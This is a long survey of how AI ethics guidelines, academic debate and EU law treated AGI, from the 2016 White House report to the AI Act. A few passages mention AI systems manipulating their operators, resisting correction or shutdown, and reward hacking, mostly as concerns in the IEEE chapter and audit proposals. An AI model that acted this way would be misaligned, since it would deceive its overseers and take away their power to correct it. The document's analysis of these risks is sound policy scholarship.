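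Barack Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it prudent to set benchmarks for general intelligence, and expected that people could see it coming over three to five decades, if it came at all. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that officials knowingly understated the technology to avoid alarming the public, citing the report's comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing. But officials whose main aim was to avoid alarm would probably not have mentioned extinction. The report's emphasis also matches what officials heard in public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, reported that many speakers at the administration's first conference on AI wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of AGI.

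### Asilomar, OpenAI and Beijing

Three months after the White House report, the same institute held a conference at Asilomar in California. It produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), which include familiar ones on privacy, responsibility and explanations for judicial decisions. The last five, headed "Longer-term Issues", begin with the advice to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since experts do not agree on any. Systems that improve or copy themselves must be under "strict safety and control measures", and people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

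Of the Asilomar principles, the one on risk goes furthest beyond the White House position. It requires people to plan for catastrophic and existential risks with effort "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one per cent chance of an event that kills eight billion people has an expected impact of 80 million deaths, so even a sceptic who thinks extinction very unlikely may have to give it a great deal of attention. The White House officials wrote that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". Under the Asilomar principle, low probability alone does not justify that position, so the officials would have to defend it by pointing to the overlap between policies.

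OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, is unusual among the guidelines of the period because its main subject is AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit. It also worried that developers might race to build AGI without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if any safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This kind of rule governs the pursuit of AGI, so a company can keep or break it even if no one ever builds AGI.

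The Charter's weakness is that OpenAI alone decides what counts as coming close to building AGI and can rewrite the text. The company issued new principles in 2026. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new principles mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, and cover AI at every level of capability.

The Beijing AI Principles, China's best-known guideline of the period, also mention AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued them in 2019 with the backing of the Ministry of Science and Technology. A principle on long-term planning encourages continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. It places fewer demands on developers than the Asilomar text because it calls for research and strategic planning but imposes no controls.

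### The European Union and UNESCO

The European Commission's expert group on AI gave AGI less prominence in its final ethics guidelines than in its draft. The draft, published in December 2018, included a passage on longer-term concerns such as artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and AGI that improves itself without supervision, all of which the group placed in the very distant future. In the final version of April 2019, the group kept a short passage calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns because their impact could be so high. It moved AGI to a footnote and added that many people think such systems are unrealistic. The change had little practical effect, because neither version gave developers any duty specific to AGI.

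UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Its long-term concerns are about how AI might change people's sense of their own agency, worth and dignity, and it contains no separate rules for AGI. Some of its general rules would still cover AGI. For example, the rule that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems applies regardless of how capable the system is.

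### The chapter that IEEE left out

In December 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest technical professional organisation, published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment. One of its eight chapters, "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", gave engineers more detailed advice on the subject than any other guideline of the time.

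The chapter's recommendations apply to AI systems before they reach human level. It treats capability as a matter of degree, which rises as a system pursues more complex objectives, with more autonomy, in a wider variety of domains. Because unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as capability rises, the chapter asks research teams to put more effort into safety as their systems improve. It also calls for tools that show how a system reasons, secure places to test it, and systems that operators can shut down or modify.

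The committee used an example from programming to argue for an early start. The designers of the language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. This saved memory and looked elegant, but it left programs open to "buffer overflow" attacks, in which an attacker supplies more data than the program has set aside room for. Buffer overflows were still among the most damaging security flaws more than four decades later, and by then too much software depended on the choice for anyone to reverse it. The committee feared that AI developers would likewise commit themselves to methods that later proved hard to make safe.

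For the same reason, the committee preferred systems that are "safe by design". It would not call a system safe if the system had a strong incentive to manipulate its operators and only restrictions on what it could do prevented it from succeeding. The committee still wanted developers to use restrictions and monitors, but as a backup.

The committee also recommended review boards of impartial experts, like those that oversee medical research. A board would follow a project from the beginning and agree in advance on events that call for a special review, such as a system that far exceeds expectations, improves itself rapidly or resists correction. This proposal counts against the White House view that the right policies are almost the same with or without AGI, because a hospital that buys a program to read scans doesn't need a board to watch for rapid self-improvement. However, the extra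 burden would fall on the few teams trying to build very capable systems, so a government could support such boards and still focus mainly on existing products.

IEEE kept the chapter on AGI in the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2017 but left it out of the first full edition in 2019. That edition's eleven chapters cover subjects from well-being to law. The acknowledgements name the committee and its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah. The editors explain there that they could not include the chapter "for timing reasons", and that IEEE might publish it later, in the same work or elsewhere, once it had passed review.

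The editors gave the same explanation for two other missing chapters, on autonomous weapons and on extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality). This supports their account, because armed forces and games companies were already using such technologies, so nobody could have dropped those chapters as science fiction. But AGI and autonomous weapons were both contested, and contested subjects may take longer to review. The editors' explanation is therefore compatible with some resistance to the AGI chapter, but it is not evidence that IEEE had decided AGI lay outside ethics.

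Parts of the 2019 edition would still apply to a general system. For example, the editors ask governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to autonomous systems. But the edition leaves out the earlier advice to engineers about increasingly capable systems, including the advice on review boards and the warning against adding safety late.

### Hagendorff's claim and his own sample

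Hagendorff searched academic databases and Google for documents from the previous five years, and chose those that covered AI ethics broadly and had proved relevant internationally. He left out most purely national documents and most company policies. The 21 texts came from fewer than 21 organisations because they included two editions of the IEEE document and three annual reports from AI Now, a research institute in New York. They ranged in length from 75 words (Microsoft) to more than 108,000 (IEEE).

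His rule for counting was clear. A document covered an issue if its writers discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph. A passing mention did not count, unless the whole document was so short that it consisted of brief mentions. He then tabulated more than 20 issues, from privacy to the protection of whistleblowers, but AGI was not among them. His claim that no document discussed it came in the text, as "the most striking aspect" of what the guidelines omitted. Applying his rule to his own sample gives a different result:

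| Document in the sample | Length in words | What it contains | Covered, by his rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | 22,787 | Several paragraphs on superintelligence, loss of control and extinction | Yes |
| IEEE, 2016 draft | 40,915 | A chapter on AGI and superintelligence | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | 646 | Five brief principles, one of which names existential risks | Yes, as a very short text |
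| OpenAI, 2018 | 441 | AGI as the main subject, with a commitment about unsafe races | Yes |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | 766 | One principle on research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Yes, as a very short text |
| EU expert group | 16,546 | A short passage on longer-term concerns | Borderline |

Five of the 21 documents therefore cover the subject. Hagendorff also wrote that no document discussed existential threats, but the Asilomar text names existential risks. The claim about "malevolent" systems could be defended on the grounds that the word is narrow. The IEEE committee, for example, feared machines with badly specified objectives more than machines with ill will.

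The version of his paper published in *Minds and Machines* in 2020 is milder. He still describes AGI as missing from the guidelines, but counts it among the omissions that their writers can justify, because the technology is speculative. He contrasts these with omissions that have no good excuse, such as the political abuse of AI. Corrêa and colleagues later reviewed 200 guidelines and found much the same priorities, with transparency, reliability and fairness at the top, which supports his account of what most writers cared about.

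### Why most guideline writers passed over AGI

The simplest explanation is that experts did not believe in AGI. Hagendorff wrote that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd", and that people who feared superintelligence tended to lack technical experience. The comments in MIRI's collection partly support him. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said it was decades away and might never come.

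But "absurd" is too strong. In a survey of AI researchers that the White House officials cited, 80 per cent thought that human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and half thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar principles. Much of the scepticism was about when AGI would arrive, and a distant date justifies saying nothing about it only if nothing useful can be done in the meantime. The IEEE committee's point about the programming language C was that early choices matter most. Academics argued over the same question in these years, often more heatedly.

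A preference for problems with technical fixes explains more. Hagendorff noticed that the most popular principles were those that engineers could express mathematically. Engineers had methods for measuring bias between groups and protecting personal data, and companies offered tools for both, but nobody could offer a tool that made an AGI safe. This preference also explains omissions unrelated to AGI. Only one of the 21 documents dealt with AI's hidden harms, such as its energy use and the low pay of workers who label training data, although these harms were already occurring. Guidelines that left out AGI therefore did not necessarily cover the worst present harms instead.

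But the preference cannot be the full explanation, because AGI safety has technical problems too, and the IEEE chapter is largely a list of them. In 2019, though, AGI safety lacked finished solutions that a company could adopt and advertise.

Guidelines were also more likely to discuss AGI when their writers included people who already worked on it. The Future of Life Institute organised Asilomar, and OpenAI existed to build AGI. Bourgon of MIRI and Mallah of the Future of Life Institute led the IEEE committee. The White House officials are an exception, though they had held a workshop on AI safety and control and had read submissions from MIRI and from Bostrom's institute. Hagendorff suggested a different explanation, that most guideline writers were computer scientists, who speculate less than philosophers do. This explains less, because computer scientists signed the Asilomar principles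 in large numbers.

Women made up about 37 per cent of the guideline authors whose names Hagendorff could find, and he argues that a male-dominated field tends to treat ethical problems as technical ones for experts to solve. That may help explain why so few guidelines dealt with care or social relationships. It does not explain why they left out AGI, since one of his examples of the imbalance is nnaisense, a company aiming at AGI with 21 men and two women on its team.

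Businesses could have reasons either to dismiss AGI or to discuss it. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American companies, dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" on the grounds that they assumed machines could become sentient. Bostrom's argument about goals had shown four years earlier that the fears do not depend on this assumption, but a lobby that wants light regulation has an obvious reason to make them look foolish. A company may equally find it convenient to talk about AGI, since promises about a machine that does not exist require no action from it. The wish to avoid regulation therefore better explains why corporate principles were vague than why they left out particular subjects.

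Not everyone in industry wanted to drop the subject of AGI. Manuel Beltran of Boeing told the White House that the benefits of narrow AI were self-evident and that nobody should impede it. He thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and he listed the ethics of pursuing it among the most pressing questions in AI research.

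## The dispute between the ethics of present AI and of future AI, from 2016

In 2016 researchers began to argue in newspapers and magazines about whether AGI deserved attention. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that "hand-wringing" over superintelligence distracted from the sexism and racism already entering machine learning systems. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested in *MIT Technology Review* that a machine more than 25 years away was not worth worrying about. Stuart Russell, also an AI researcher, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that such a machine could be worth worrying about. Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*.

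Many presentists had no particular interest in ethics. Baum explains that most AI researchers kept to current systems because they could test them, and because working on human-level machines might damage their reputations. When Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was making a point about what people can usefully study.

Futurists, like critics of bias, start from the principle that every human life counts equally. They argue that because far more people may live in the future than are alive now, anything that could permanently change humanity's course matters enormously. Baum finds it ironic that the same belief in equality leads one person to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing and another to set it aside.

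### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

Critics accused ethicists of wasting effort on imaginary machines before this dispute began. Predictions about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, in the early 2000s included indefinite life and direct links between minds and machines. Ethicists began to debate who would have a right to these things. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that they were making a future seem credible when nobody had good reason to expect it.

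He described how a speaker can begin a sentence with something that may never happen and end it with a duty that binds people today. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version of this claim, anyone who doubts that current research will stop ageing is already complicit in murder. Listeners then argue about the duty without examining the prediction.

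Extrapolation makes it easier to slide from imagining a technology to expecting it. In 2002, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40. According to notes from a workshop on the technology, patients might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that spelling out letters was not an early form of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, because rising test scores are evidence that AGI is coming only if the tests measure some part of it.

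Nordmann also criticised Bostrom's 2006 argument that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of such machines. Nordmann compared this to creationists telling biologists to prove evolution beyond all doubt, because in both cases the person making the surprising claim shifts the burden of proof to everyone else. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom's conclusion, because he asked people to consider a possibility, and that only requires the probability to be large enough to matter.

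Nordmann did accept some forecasts, such as global warming, because people had checked that the trend was real before they debated what to do, and the forecast did not depend on any scientific breakthrough. By this standard, the case for discussing AGI was weak in 2007 and is much stronger now, because language models already do many unrelated tasks. But better language models support only the "if", the premise that AGI could be built. The prediction that machines will take control still needs a separate argument about their goals and opportunities.

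The same progress has weakened the case Hanssen and Nichele made in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (2019) for keeping debate about AGI separate from the ethics of narrow AI. They wrote that no current method had any common-sense reasoning and that nobody had a theory of how to achieve it. An ethics that excludes AGI on technical grounds has to be revised whenever the technology changes. Another reason they gave, which does not depend on a forecast, was that utopian and dystopian stories about AGI could damage public trust in ordinary applications and overshadow the question of how to regulate them.

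Other philosophers replied to Nordmann that without speculation, research would go ahead with no ethical guidance. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, added the familiar argument that ethicists should start early so that policy does not lag behind technology. Defenders of speculation also appealed to the expected impact of unlikely disasters, as the Asilomar principles later did. But there are many such disasters, and an ethicist planning a year's work also needs to know whether that work would make any of them less likely or less harmful.

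Nordmann also objected that people cannot really imagine being radically different from what they are, and so have no standpoint from which to judge such a change. This objection has some force against plans to redesign human beings, but much less against worries about AGI, because people who fear that a machine will kill them or take their livelihood are judging familiar losses by the standards they already have.

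Nordmann's argument leaves plenty of room for an ethics that mentions AGI. He did not object to philosophers using an improbable scenario to learn something about the present, as long as they did not come to believe it. Stahl kept AGI in his survey for much the same reason. Nordmann also wanted ethicists to examine the visions that researchers use to justify currently funded work, which they can do without deciding whether those visions are plausible. His objection therefore counts against judging future systems as if they were already on their way, but it supports judging the pursuit of AGI.

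### Attempts at reconciliation

Baum proposed to redraw the line between the factions. Presentists and futurists who care about AI's effects on society would together form a "societalist" faction, and their opponents would be "intellectualists", who want to develop AI for its own sake. He suggested three things for societalists to work on together:

- Social norms. Researchers who come to see public benefit as part of their job may keep the habit when today's distant technology becomes current.
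- Technical research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, dealt with accidents such as reward hacking, and Amodei reported praise for it from both factions.
- Policy. A government that hires AI experts to deal with self-driving cars will have them available when it faces more advanced systems.

Baum advised advocates to emphasise near-term problems, because more people care about them. He expected some of the people this drew in to reflect on future generations and become futurists. A presentist might suspect that the advice was meant to recruit futurists.

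A bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone would admit to being an intellectualist. OpenAI's Charter promises to use AGI for everyone's benefit, so OpenAI is societalist by its stated aims, and so is a critic who thinks that nobody should build AGI. Baum's new division puts them on the same side, although they disagree about the main question of whether to build AGI.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, kept the division between the two camps but gave each a reason to read the other's work. They argued that today's policies and collaborations could affect outcomes much later, so anyone who cares about the distant future should care how those efforts turn out. Researchers who work on privacy or bias could also use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

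Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. One writer they cite defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, so an issue could be both or neither. They replaced the single distinction with four, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether the work concerns current AI or much more advanced AI.
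- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the effects well or can only speculate about them.
- Extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to the largest.

Etzioni's article shows how the old labels misled people. In answer to Bostrom, he used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom had not claimed that it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two men really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem in advance, which the survey could not settle.

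### Facial recognition and loss of control

Facial recognition was a standard example of a near-term issue, and losing control of an advanced AI system was a standard example of a long-term one. Both issues look different when assessed on the four dimensions.

Police forces can already use facial recognition to identify people in a crowd, and they may arrest someone because the software mistakes them for someone else. Using facial recognition for surveillance could have much larger effects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite evidence that governments from closed autocracies to advanced democracies use AI surveillance. They worry that it could help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

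| Dimension | Facial recognition | Loss of control to an advanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing, narrow systems | Usually well beyond current systems, though people disagree about how far |
| Impacts | Immediate for a person under arrest; possibly lasting for a political system | Possibly permanent; the starting date depends on technical progress |
| Certainty | High that surveillance is spreading; low about its long-term political effects | Low overall, though researchers can study parts of the problem, such as reward hacking, in current systems |
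| Extremity | From one wrongful arrest to the repression of a whole population | From the damage one system does before people stop it to human extinction |

The label "near-term" obscured the possibility of very long-lasting effects from existing technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this combination, and they placed their own work in that category. "Long-term" also failed to distinguish effects that begin late from effects that last. For example, if AI progresses quickly, people could lose control of a system within a few years and never regain it.

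The capabilities dimension in their scheme runs from current to much more advanced AI, which mixes how powerful a system is with how many different things it can do. This matters for the question of AGI because a facial recognition system, for example, could become far more accurate without becoming any more general. Setting rules by breadth of ability therefore requires a fifth dimension.

Two people may place facial recognition and loss of control at the same points on all four dimensions and still choose to work on different problems, because one believes that people have special duties to those alive today or to the worst off. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore asked researchers to state such beliefs openly.

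Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher returned to the dispute in 2023, in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks*. They recommended keeping the evaluation of particular risks separate from the politics of risk, and warned that without a better discussion, society might manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. The separation is useful because people often move from judging a risk to judging the politics around it without noticing. For example, if a company gains from talk of extinction, that is a reason to examine its evidence more closely, but it does not make extinction less likely.

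### Agreement on policy without agreement on theory

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that the camps could cooperate without resolving their disagreement. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. Such an agreement makes sense when the theoretical disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and both sides want to solve an urgent practical problem.

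They named four areas of AI policy that might qualify: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on using AI to watch and steer citizens. Both camps could support the same limits in the last area, one because it worries about surveillance today and the other because it worries that some future government could use such tools to fix its own values in place indefinitely.

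Suppose that both camps support a law letting independent auditors test a general model before its release. One camp wants the auditors to look for bias against job applicants, and the other wants them to check whether the model resists being switched off. The camps may agree until the law passes, then disagree if the auditors have enough money for only one set of tests, because they never settled which matters more. Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreements they propose could be brittle in this way.

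Stix and Maas also warn that people who agree too early may stop a discussion that would have led them all to a better policy, and that people may agree on words so vague that nobody has to do anything, such as a principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development. Many of the guidelines of the 2010s were this vague. Stix and Maas contrast such a principle with a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass.

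Their evidence that unity helps comes from the history of other technologies. They argue that nanotechnologists lost influence over policy by quarrelling publicly in 2003. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed aims and helped to prepare the arms control treaty of 1972. These cases are suggestive, but a Cold War treaty and a dispute among chemists and engineers differ in many ways besides unity, and a handful of examples cannot isolate its effect.

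### Present AI as a source of existential risk

Most of these proposals asked people who study present AI to cooperate with people who study existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen questioned whether the two subjects were divided in the right place, arguing that existing AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely even if nobody ever built AGI.

They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity but could push governments to build or use weapons that would.

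Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways present AI could do something similar. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and systems that maximise the time people spend on a site tend to promote content that makes them angry. Voters may become more polarised as a result, and their representatives less willing to compromise on laws about climate change or nuclear weapons. Misinformation can also lead people to refuse vaccines, which would matter far more in a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Governments that compete over AI may spend less on other dangers, distrust one another more and, if they are nuclear powers, come closer to war.

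If companies or governments, to stay ahead, get used to neglecting safety in present AI, they may still be neglecting it when somebody builds an AGI that is much harder to control.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that these routes are plausible but not how much they matter. They call their claim a hypothesis, do not estimate the size of any effect, and largely leave out the ways AI could reduce existential risk. The idea of a risk factor is also so broad that it could include a financial crisis or a corrupt government, and a person who wants to reduce existential risk cannot give priority to every risk factor. Such a person might accept the whole argument and still decide that AGI is the greater danger. But they would have to compare the two dangers, since they could no longer exclude present AI from the subject just because it is not AGI.

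Critics of present AI may not welcome this support, because it seems to imply that discrimination and surveillance matter only when they raise the risk of extinction. If police arrest a man because of a software error, he suffers an injustice whether or not the arrest affects humanity's prospects. An argument based on risk factors can give futurists another reason to help him, but it should not replace the injustice as a reason.

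### Engineers and philosophers who write about AGI

A discourse analysis of 81 articles and books on the ethics of AGI gives some evidence against attributing the dispute to academic training, with engineers on one side and philosophers on the other. Its author searched an engineering database and a philosophy database in 2019, read the results closely and sorted their ethical claims into themes. Thirty-eight works came from the engineering database, 39 from the philosophy one and four from both.

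The two groups agreed that the ethics of AGI was mainly about reducing existential risk. Both were concerned about future generations and thought it was important to understand consciousness better, since a conscious machine might suffer or bear responsibility for its actions. They also expected AGI to complicate the idea of a human being, because people might merge with machines.

Writers in the engineering and philosophical literatures disagreed about who should govern AGI. The engineering writers favoured technical experts, arguing that voters may fear new technology and politicians think about the next election. The philosophical writers wanted more democratic control. They doubted that everyone would benefit equally, and some questioned whether anyone could be an expert on a machine that did not exist. They were also warier of the idea that an AGI might discover moral truths for us.

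The engineering literature was more inclined towards moral rules, although both engineers and philosophers criticised the view that only consequences matter. The author had expected engineers to judge actions by their consequences and philosophers to prefer rules.

The agreement on existential risk is less impressive than it looks, because the author searched for works on ethics that used terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence", and people who think the subject absurd seldom write about it at length. The search would therefore have missed most presentists. The analysis does show that people who accept AGI as a subject can still disagree about who should decide whether and how to build it. That disagreement concerns power in the present, and it would remain even if every presentist came to accept AGI as a subject.

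### Who works with whom

By 2021 the academic literature contained several proposals for reconciling the two sides. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who had co-written papers since 2020. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers.

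Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify the papers. A paper was "pure" safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, and likewise for ethics. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two. They classified authors in the same way by combining each author's papers, and built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

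Their main measure was homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same camp, which was 83.1%. If people chose co-authors regardless of camp, the share would be about half.

The figure of 83.1% overstates how neatly the field divides, because Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the camps, there were therefore about 277 among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, were within a camp. This calculation works only if everyone in it belongs to one camp or the other, so it either left out the mixed authors or put each of them in a camp.

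Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain their results by comparing the real network with two kinds of randomized network, known as null models. In one, they kept all the links but shuffled the labels, so a safety author might become an ethics author. In the other, they kept each person's number of links but changed whom the links joined. Homophily in the real network was higher than chance would explain under either model.

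The comparison with shuffled labels gives less support to their claim that a few people connect the camps. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, although the detailed results count authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, compared with 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Most co-authorship networks depend heavily on a few prolific people, and this one would do so even if the labels meant nothing.

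Roytburg and Miller also measured how often two authors were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links. This was true of 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Pairs of ethics authors were connected slightly less often, at 15.0%, which suggests that some of the distance between the camps comes from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups.

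Sorting papers by keyword also causes problems. A paper with only one matching keyword always counts as purely safety or purely ethics, so short abstracts make the field look more divided. The keyword lists also separate subjects that overlap. "Interpretability" and "AI transparency" count as safety, while "transparency" alone counts as ethics. "Jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) counts as safety even when the paper is about a chatbot already on sale. The study therefore measures a division between two vocabularies, and many of its safety papers have nothing to do with AGI.

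Roytburg and Miller's network also cannot show whether the camps have moved closer together, because it combines all the years. They did not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, whose members may keep to themselves just as much. They found that many people use both vocabularies, but that people who use only one seldom write papers with people who use only the other. People who wanted to reconcile the camps had mostly asked for cooperation on policy, which does not require joint papers.

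Roytburg and Miller want the camps to share methods. Safety researchers have developed tools for studying how a neural network reaches its answers, and an auditor could use them to look for racial bias in a lending program. This would be a practical test of whether the camps can work together, since the auditor and the safety researcher would not need to agree about AGI.

They also complain that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. This is truer of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* than of the 2025 edition they cite.

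## How law moved from uses of AI to general-purpose models, from 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, which classified AI systems by their use. The version passed in 2024 has a separate chapter on models that can do many different things. Three American states have since passed laws on the most powerful of these models. Lawmakers thus made breadth of ability a legal category while academics were still arguing over whether AGI deserved their attention.

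### Three ways to set the scope of a rule

Every law or code needs a material scope, the set of systems and activities it applies to. Voluntary principles could leave the scope vague, but a court has to know whether a law covers a particular program. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems and found three approaches.

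The "Switch" divides systems into AI and everything else. A 2020 IEEE standard, for example, covers computer systems that act with some autonomy and adapt to their context, but not an expert system that only arranges information for a human. A Switch is easy to apply, but autonomy and adaptation come in degrees, so any single cutoff will cover too many systems or too few.

The "Ladder" ranks uses by risk. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, from no special measures for software with negligible potential for harm to a ban on software with intolerable potential for harm. This ranking focuses effort where harm is likely, but somebody has to assess every use beforehand, and a manager who wants a project to go ahead has a reason to rate its risk low.

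The "Matrix" classifies systems along several dimensions at once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a system's setting, data, type of model and task. This gives the fullest picture, but it takes the most work and goes out of date fastest, because new techniques keep adding categories.

Mökander and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a classification fits its purpose, how simple it is and how long it lasts. They add that a Switch lasts longer if it refers to what a system can do rather than to a technique, such as neural networks, or a use, such as facial recognition. This is a reason to base rules on breadth of ability, provided somebody can measure it.

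The drug company AstraZeneca faced the problem of scope when it tried to apply the ethical principles it had published in 2020. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months and interviewed 18 people. (AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.) The company's internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for decades. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics.

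AstraZeneca set the scope of its AI rules by listing the functions they covered, with examples, and left AI itself loosely defined. The rules covered an automated test that assigns patients to the arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. The company then rated the covered systems as low, medium or high risk. The examples helped staff judge their own projects, but they did not give the company a complete inventory of its AI systems. Outside auditors who arrived in 2021 had to rely on the business to choose which projects they examined in depth.

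A company can tolerate this kind of ambiguity more easily than a legislature can. Still, AstraZeneca's list suggests that people can agree on which systems need rules without agreeing on what intelligence is. The European Union later took a similar approach to general-purpose models.

### A draft law built on uses

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI very broadly, covering software made with machine learning, hand-written logic or statistics. Its rules depended on the risk of each use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, including recruitment, credit and policing. It required chatbots to disclose that they were machines and put no new duties on most other software.

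This suited the ethics of present AI well. The hiring tool that rejected a well-qualified woman would have been high-risk whether it ran on a neural network or on rules written by a specialist.

The Ladder worked only if a system had an "intended purpose", which the draft took from the provider's instructions and advertising. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had no particular purpose. Customers could ask it to draft an advertisement or rank job applicants. A firm that built it into a hiring tool would have had to meet the high-risk duties, including duties about training data it had never seen. OpenAI had the data but could argue that these duties did not apply to it because it did not sell a hiring tool.

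Slovenia, which chaired the Council of national governments in late 2021, proposed to make the gap explicit by stating that a general-purpose system would not come under the Act merely because a company had put it on the market. France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed this approach. That December, the Council agreed that general-purpose systems that customers could use in high-risk ways should meet some of the high-risk requirements. The agreement came within a week of ChatGPT's release but followed months of drafting, so the chatbot's popularity cannot explain it.

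The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It placed duties on the makers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers later used them. Developers train these models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks.

### Who wanted general-purpose models in the law

Model developers mostly wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways, according to documents *Time* published the next year. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

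They had a commercial interest, but they also argued that a rule about the model burdens every product built on it equally, whether the product writes birthday poems or rejects applicants. Supporters of such rules reply that some faults, such as a bias against women applicants, are in the model itself, and that many firms building on it lack the means to find them.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, had been asking since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems, largely because it worried about much more capable ones. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and other AI ethics researchers asked for the same thing for different reasons, in a statement signed by more than 50 experts and organisations. Gebru, Hanna and many of the others rejected talk of AGI as hype.

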